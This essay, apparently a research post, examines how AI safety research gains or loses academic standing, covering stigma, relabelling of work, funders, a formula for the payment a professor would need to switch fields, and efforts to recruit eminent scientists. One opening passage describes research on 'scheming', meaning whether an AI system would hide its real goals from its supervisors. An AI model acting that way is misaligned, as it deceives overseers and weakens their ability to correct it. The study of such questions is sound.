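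Research on "scheming" is an intermediate case. Researchers study whether an AI system would hide its real goals from the people supervising it. This question is central to many arguments about extinction, but they use ordinary experiments to study it. The conference count included only 34 papers on scheming and deception. Transformer describes a critique published in 2025 that compares this work to the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted chimpanzees to talk read too much into their signs. The critics thought researchers who fear rogue AI could make the same mistake, and noted that a small, tight-knit group had written most of the papers.

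The first part of that criticism is about evidence, and any experimental field should expect it. The second part is about the researchers being criticized, and is closer to the old suspicion of missionaries. It can still be a fair point, because friends who expect the same result are less likely to catch one another's errors. One reporter who covered the critique stressed that its authors take the risks seriously and therefore want better research on them, whereas Krueger's labmates in 2014 were not offering to improve his methods.

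Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability who trained outside universities ignore the existing literature and reinvent its methods. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. A professor can answer these complaints about originality and priorities in her next paper, but she could do little if colleagues thought she had joined a cult.

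AAAI's call for papers includes the question of how people could control systems that surpass human intelligence "in some respects", a question many deep learning researchers would have found embarrassing in 2014. The call doesn't mention extinction. If it is a rough guide to what scientists can now say, a professor can probably write about controlling superhuman machines without much damage to her reputation, as long as she doesn't say what she thinks will happen if people fail to control them.

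### Do authors leave the motive out?

There is some evidence that people in the field describe their work more mildly in public than among themselves. In late 2025 Transformer gave MATS's full name as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". On its 2026 selection page the name is "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", which sounds less like philosophy and more like engineering. MATS also invites applicants to launch a career in alignment and security. One former fellow thought its website should tell applicants that AI could kill everyone. The former fellow argued that an organisation trying to reach the Moon should say so, not express an interest in "aerospace challenges". Another commenter replied that general audiences mostly laugh nervously when you speak seriously about the stakes.

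Those examples concern recruitment. With research papers, it is hard even to tell whether something is missing. The conference count does not include a score for each paper's relevance to existential risk, because the language model's ratings were poor and human judgements sometimes contradicted one another.

Most of the newer authors may have no such motive to hide. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers came from or acknowledged an organisation or funder dedicated to AI safety. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. The count misses some connections, and many people who worry about extinction have no grant. Still, most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the community that started the field.

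A better test would look at authors who have stated their motive elsewhere. Researchers who apply to a donor worried about extinction have every reason to mention that motive in the application. If their papers regularly omit it, they probably either fear reviewers or sensibly want to keep their claims within what the experiments support. Asking them, or checking whether they put the paragraph on motive back after acceptance, might help to distinguish the two.

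### Two readings of relabelling

Some of the field's growth probably comes from researchers relabelling work they were already doing. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists the papers in AAAI's alignment track alphabetically by author. The first is about making language models aware of risks. The second is about explaining an AI system's decisions using typical parts of the things it recognises, which could easily have been published as explainable AI without mentioning alignment.

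The optimistic reading is that a broad label introduces good researchers to the harder problems. Someone who joins because of an interest in robustness will meet colleagues who worry about loss of control, hear the arguments from them instead of from a web forum, and may later take up their questions. Tripodi and colleagues found that professors usually change direction by adding a topic to the ones they have, and in a broad field the new topic can be close to the old ones. Newcomers can also do useful work without sharing the worry. One safety researcher gave the example of building good software tools for alignment research, which takes skill but doesn't require a view on extinction.

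On a pessimistic reading, companies would have paid for most of this work anyway. An engineer who installs AI models in hospital radiology clinics described having to build extra models just to check that each image showed the right part of the body. Every firm in his position has a financial reason to care about robustness. Some long-standing alignment researchers add that their core problems need focused attention, and that people working on something else will rarely solve them by accident. One commenter on this argument guessed that not knowing about existential risk might reduce the value of a person's work by as little as 10% or as much as 98%.

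Suppose specialists write 100 papers a year, each of which reduces existential risk by one unit, and relabelling adds 900 papers by newcomers, each worth a tenth of a unit. The newcomers' papers then contribute 90 units, nearly doubling the total. But if 80% of those papers would have appeared anyway under another name, the new label accounts for only 18 of the 90 units. The first group could therefore be right about the quality of the newcomers' work even if the second is right that the label changed little.

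The newcomers' choice of problems also matters. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its designers tell it only to minimise dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or tear open the cushions, so nobody can sell such a robot until someone finds a better way to specify what people want. Commercial research and alignment research overlap almost completely on problems like that, but much less on whether a system more capable than its supervisors would deceive them, because a company can sell a product for years before that becomes a practical difficulty.

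Relabelling the work has mixed effects on researchers' reputations. A student who fears extinction can now work on interpretability alongside hundreds of others without attracting attention. But she also has a reason to stay quiet about her motive, because many of her colleagues came for the technical problems and may not want the public to associate them with predictions of doom.

### What still deters academics in 2026

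Academics working on AI safety would face several obstacles even if every professor respected the subject. Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, Transformer reports. These obstacles also discourage academics who work on translation or speech recognition, so they are not a penalty for working on safety.

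Some researchers worried about AI risk also think universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to start a six-year doctorate, even if the department would welcome them.

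A university may now be the safer place to do research that might embarrass an AI company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. Speaking openly was a risk for him because his employer wanted to protect its business, and a professor with tenure would largely escape that risk.

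Public funding is the hardest case to classify. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have a limited appetite for alignment research. Stigma among reviewers could explain this, but so could tight budgets, politics or an assumption that companies will pay. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Stanford HAI attributes the American refusal to a turn towards deregulation and an "innovation-first" approach, while the British government complained that the text paid too little attention to national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, although it still employed Paul Christiano as head of safety.

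One way to separate these pressures is to ask how each would change if a professor kept her research but reworded the paper. Rewording wouldn't ease a shortage of computing power. Replacing "safety" with "security" might end political hostility to the word, even if her colleagues had never objected to it. If her colleagues really object to the mention of extinction, she could keep "safety" and delete the paragraph about extinction. An American professor in 2026 may have reason to make both changes, and a reader of the finished paper couldn't tell whether she had been worried about Washington or about the reviewers.

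## Whether money can offset the loss of standing

A donor who wants senior scientists to work on existential risk could offer them money to make up for the respect they would lose. Employers do something similar when they pay more for dangerous or unpleasant work. The compensating payment is the smallest sum for which a particular person would accept a job or topic with a given drawback. For a professor, it has to compensate for what she would lose by changing field as well as for the stigma, and taking the money may damage her reputation further.

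### The smallest sum a professor would accept

Suppose changing field would cost a professor P, the stigma would cost her S, and she sees a value of B in doing the work, all measured in dollars. If nobody minded her taking the money, she would accept anything above P + S − B. But colleagues may suspect that she holds her new opinions because someone pays her to. Let k be the standing she loses for each dollar she receives, also measured in dollars. A payment of m is then worth m − km to her, and the smallest sum she would accept is

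m = (P + S − B) / (1 − k).

In an invented example, P is $100,000, S is $200,000 and B is $50,000. If k is 0, she would accept $250,000. If k is 0.5, half of every dollar makes up for lost respect, so she needs $500,000. If k is 1 or more, each dollar loses her at least a dollar's worth of standing, so no sum is enough.

Raising the offer is therefore an expensive way to recruit her. With k at 0.5, if an argument convinced her that the work was worth $200,000 to her, she would accept $200,000 instead of $500,000. Alternatively, a funder whom her colleagues trusted might lower k to 0.1, and she would accept about $278,000. If B were larger than P + S, she would do the work unpaid, and a donor who insisted on paying her might only make it look as if she had been bought.

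In practice, k probably isn't the same for every dollar. Colleagues would hardly notice a month's summer salary, but they would discuss a fee of $5 million. Beyond some point, the extra money in a bigger offer might not make up for the extra standing she would lose.

Unlike salary, a research grant can't be spent on a house. If she values a dollar of grant money at 25 cents of personal income, she would need a $1 million grant to match a $250,000 payment. But colleagues expect professors to seek grants, and winning one from a respected public agency is an honour. For such a grant, k could be negative, which would lower the sum she needs. It would probably be much higher for a personal fee from a donor known for party politics.

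### What it takes to redirect a scientist

The best evidence on how much money it takes to change what scientists study comes from a study of American medical research, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The National Institutes of Health lets most applicants propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets money aside for a particular subject and invites proposals. Myers based his estimate on these invitations, comparing the text of each with scientists' earlier publications and looking at who applied.

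He found that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The standard deviation measures how much new projects typically vary in their distance from old ones. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the increase as an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could offer larger grants, better odds or both.

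One of Myers's examples is a team that had tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals. An average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be work on a vaccine to protect the monkeys against a relative of HIV. Myers's estimate implies that the team would need about four times the expected funding to prefer the average project to the close one, even though most outsiders would say it was doing the same job in both.

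Money attracted applicants, but much less than familiarity did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to an invitation had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These scientists had little stigma to overcome. The NIH is a highly respected funder, and it convened a separate panel of reviewers for each invitation, so applicants didn't have to win over people who disliked the topic. However, the invitations were for less popular subjects. NIH staff told Myers that they used them to fill gaps in the research they were funding, and the director of one institute said that some were for risky science that might suffer in ordinary peer review. Scientists may have had their own reasons for neglecting those subjects, which would make them seem less willing to change subjects for funding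 than they generally are.

Much of the cost of changing topics may also be specific to medicine. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A machine learning professor who moves into alignment can keep her computers and most of her software. But Myers's estimate also includes scientists' tastes and the difficulty of thinking about an unfamiliar problem, and those would affect her too.

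If each further standard deviation also required a fourfold increase, a professor who moved by two would need sixteen times the funding, and one who moved by three would need sixty-four times. These larger figures are unreliable because the study is about much smaller moves. They do suggest that a donor, who only has to move scientists whose work is already close, would waste a lot of money trying to turn a database specialist into an alignment researcher when somebody in reinforcement learning was available.

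The grants may be worth their high price. Myers estimated how productive they were, and in the published article he concluded that the extra cost of directing research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. But in an earlier abstract, he found only that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar".

### Pay and the freedom to publish

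If scientists accept lower salaries for the chance to earn recognition, then a higher salary could in principle make up for lost standing. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for this trade-off among biologists taking jobs in companies, some of which let researchers pursue and publish their own research. The best scientists may get both more money and more freedom, so Stern compared the different offers that each biologist had received. He found that companies that allowed this freedom offered lower salaries.

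He considered two reasons for companies to let their scientists publish. Scientists may have a taste for science and accept lower pay to satisfy it, or publishing may help a company get early access to other people's discoveries. The lower wages suggest the first reason, although a young biologist may also publish now to earn more in her next job.

Later surveys have challenged the idea that scientists in general accept lower pay in order to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept in industrial research jobs that did or did not let them publish. Many cared little about publishing, some would have given it up for nothing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. Their larger study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering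 and again found that they differed widely in how much they valued publishing, with some unwilling to give it up.

Sauermann and Roach's respondents were answering questions about hypothetical jobs, with nothing at stake, while Stern's biologists were choosing between real ones. But an average from the job market can easily hide the variation that Sauermann and Roach found, and that variation matters more to a donor. Professors probably also differ in how much money would make up for a loss of standing.

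*The Price of Silence* reports that abler scientists wanted a larger premium to give up publishing, mainly because they valued it more. If the same is true of reputation, the professors a donor most wants will be the most expensive, and a generous offer open to everyone will attract people who had little standing to lose or didn't much care about it. The premium also depended on why scientists valued publishing, and those who valued it mainly for its help in the job market asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Likewise, a professor who wants respect because it leads to a good post might accept a good post instead, while one who wants the respect itself is harder to compensate.

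The sums also have to compete with what AI companies offer. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Many of them, then, will give up some academic recognition for a job with a much higher salary, though such jobs usually also come with better computers and different colleagues.

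This evidence is hard to apply to the professors who remain. Anyone who could get such a job but stays at a university has already turned down far more than the $250,000 in the example. She may value her independence, teaching or subject more than the extra money, so a donor who offers her a salary to change her subject may not persuade her.

### The idea of paying Terence Tao

The most ambitious version of the idea is to offer the best living mathematicians a fortune to work on existential risk from AI. The person usually suggested is Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles. For years, members of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have discussed paying him.

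Yudkowsky said that his institute would "absolutely" pay Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But whenever he asked about approaching someone like that, his advisers told him that money can't make people at Tao's level work on problems that don't interest them. He added that his side had already verified extensively that offering money didn't particularly work for university professors. His testimony is relevant, especially since he had reason to want the opposite result, but he gave no names or sums, so it's hard to know whether the professors turned down large fees or small grants.

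In 2022 a LessWrong user known as P. quoted Yudkowsky's comment and drafted an email to Tao. The draft also mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had talked on a podcast about assembling a team, including Tao, once human-level AI was near. Readers thought the email would do more harm than good. One complained that it sounded like an order. Another, with a background in mathematics, pointed out that strangers were always telling Tao he was spending his time on the wrong things, and that he sensibly ignored them. This reader wrote that AI safety was "still a rather fringe idea amongst academics", partly because it was speculative and lacked concreteness.

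P. then announced that someone with a much better chance of success would soon try to contact Tao. A later reader asked for news, but nobody in the discussion reported an offer or a reply.

Greg Colbourn had meanwhile been working on a more detailed plan. His *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023) proposed an invitation-only fellowship that might pay $5 million for a year's work on alignment. He would consider contracts as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion. The fellow's university could also receive money, for instance $5 million for UCLA alongside $10 million for Tao. Fellows might begin with a two-week retreat, so that donors would make the large offers only to people who had become interested.

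Colbourn worried that academics would find such sums outrageous, and that if the money came from a lone cryptocurrency millionaire, they might dismiss the donor as a crackpot and think less of the whole field. He therefore wanted leading universities and eminent academics to run the fellowship. But he recognised that they would be more likely to agree if alignment already had some prestige, so the plan partly depended on the prestige it was meant to create.

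He approached people and organisations who could have started it, but none did. He later said that several major funders knew of the idea, but none was keen enough even to try the retreat. He thought they were probably wary of the risks. The idea of paying Tao got no further than drafts and private enquiries. Somebody may have asked him privately, but neither Colbourn nor P. reports that he received or refused an offer, so the episode isn't evidence that money fails to persuade people like him.

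Colbourn notes that the Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, who all kept working in areas very close to their earlier research. Abhinav Kumar left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. So money, or what comes with it, can get eminent mathematicians to change employer and occasionally occupation. Huawei's recruits fit Myers's findings well, because the company got their names and time without having to pay them to change subject.

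Yudkowsky had another objection, which would apply even if Tao said yes. He argued that people who excel where results are quick to check may do badly where nobody can tell good work from bad, and that the donors couldn't tell either. Colbourn answered that the stakes justified an experiment. It would cost less to start with people who already saw some value in the work. One reader suggested Maxim Kontsevich, another Fields medallist, who had said on a 2014 panel that human-level AI in mathematics was plausible within our lifetimes and that working on it might be immoral. He would therefore start with a higher B in the formula.

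### Whom the grant programmes drew

Donors have mostly offered research grants of fairly ordinary size. The Future of Life Institute ran the first large programme in 2015 with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. It received nearly 300 applications and awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. Bostrom got the largest grant, $1.5 million for a policy centre, and the other 36 averaged about $150,000.

The winners included Russell, who was already convinced, but also respected computer scientists who had never been known as advocates, such as Vincent Conitzer and Thomas Dietterich. Dietterich's project, on systems that detect unusual data and explain what they have found, was close to his other research. Eight years later he objected to the gloomy slant of the AI Impacts survey. The donor had paid him to do safety research without changing his view of the donor's fears. Nothing suggests that the grant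 harmed him, and he was president of the field's main professional association when he received it.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Its founder, Stuart Russell, had been warning about the risk in public for three years by then, so the money can't have bought his opinion. The grant let him support doctoral students and connected the subject to established professors of robotics and game theory who could contribute without leaving their specialities.

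OpenAI came closer to paying people to switch fields. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to support research on controlling superhuman AI, a goal it called superalignment. University laboratories could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it as a stipend. OpenAI said applicants needed no experience of alignment and that it particularly wanted newcomers. The $75,000 stipend was a large raise for a student. But OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. A professor who changes field commits to the new one for ten or twenty years, and would be unwise to do so because of a company's short-term priorities.

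Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It invited researchers from fields including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, and described the problems in terms familiar to them. Some of the support came from companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A successful applicant could still tell her department that she had won a competitive government grant, which would probably help her standing more than the same sum from a billionaire.

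In 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas in which people could apply. A long list is a sensible response to scientists' reluctance to change topics, since a professor is more likely to find one close to her existing work. But it also makes it easy for her to apply with a project she was going to do anyway.

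We therefore can't judge from the winners' names how much the money changed. It would be better to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see what each group was working on five years later. If both groups had moved into AI safety, the grants mostly went to people who would have moved anyway. If only the winners had moved, the money mattered, though it might have helped by paying for students and computers rather than by making up for lost respect.

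### When the donor is the problem

Some academics object to the funders of existential risk research. The mathematically trained reader who criticised the email to Tao thought that links with effective altruism made at least some academics sceptical. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys likewise pointed to the organisation's funders. Colleagues may assume that a professor who takes such money shares all of the donor's views, including those unrelated to her research.

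The worst case was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known supporters of effective altruism. In 2022 its charitable arm, the Future Fund, promised more than $100 million in grants, many of them for AI safety, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's views on AI. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Colbourn had been about to publish his plan for $5 million fellowships, but he held it back for months because it seemed inappropriate to talk about spending so much money.

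FTX's collapse also created a financial risk. The company's bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover money it had given to charities, and researchers who had been counting on grants lost them. After that, a department could reasonably hesitate to hire someone on a donor's promise of funding, even if nobody there thought less of alignment research.

The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and condemned any deception by the company's leaders. Other donors could fairly reply that they had nothing to do with the fraud. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Recipients can add that who paid for an experiment does not determine whether it is sound. This is a good defence of a paper's results, but a weaker one of the field's choice of questions, which donors influence when they decide what to fund.

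FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share of papers on safety at the main machine learning conferences rose in each of the following years. The scandal evidently didn't stop the field from growing, but it may have kept some people away, and we can't know how much faster the field would have grown without it.

Donors can also lose respectability without fraud. When Musk paid for the 2015 grants, many AI researchers thought he was ill-informed about AI, but few would have seen his money as partisan. He has since become one of the largest Republican donors, and Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats. Alabrese and colleagues tested partisan tweets, not partisan funders, but a professor choosing between two equal grants in 2026 would have reason to prefer one from a government agency or a politically mixed group of donors.

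### Did conviction come before the money?

Bengio's career is the clearest case of a very eminent scientist moving into the subject. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt's foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio had changed his mind about the danger more than two years before he launched LawZero with this funding.

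An older grant strengthens the case. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute $2.4 million for research on the risks of advanced AI, part of it for his own group. A donor worried about these risks had funded him for five years before ChatGPT alarmed him, so the money alone did not change his mind. It may still have kept him in touch with people who took the risk seriously, and perhaps he changed his mind faster because of it.

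In terms of the formula, Bengio's B had grown larger than his P and S together, so he needed no compensating payment. The $30 million paid for staff and computing power, without which he could have written essays and given speeches but not done much research. He was also unusually safe from suspicion, since few colleagues would think that a Turing Award winner in his sixties had taken up the subject to get a grant. It would be much easier to accuse a 35-year-old with the same opinions and donors of doing that.

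Before Scott Aaronson moved to OpenAI, he had known the arguments about AI risk for years and had said he would need a well-posed technical problem to draw him in. Then readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, and Jan Leike of OpenAI followed up with a serious offer. According to one LessWrong commenter, Aaronson had been provisionally willing to take a year off for $500,000.

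Money may not have been Scott Aaronson's only reason for joining OpenAI, which also offered him a job at a respected company and colleagues who were building the systems he would be thinking about. His best-known project there was a way of hiding a statistical signal in a chatbot's output, so that people could later detect that a machine had written it. The project drew on the mathematics of randomness and computation that he had long studied. He took leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI and kept his professorship.
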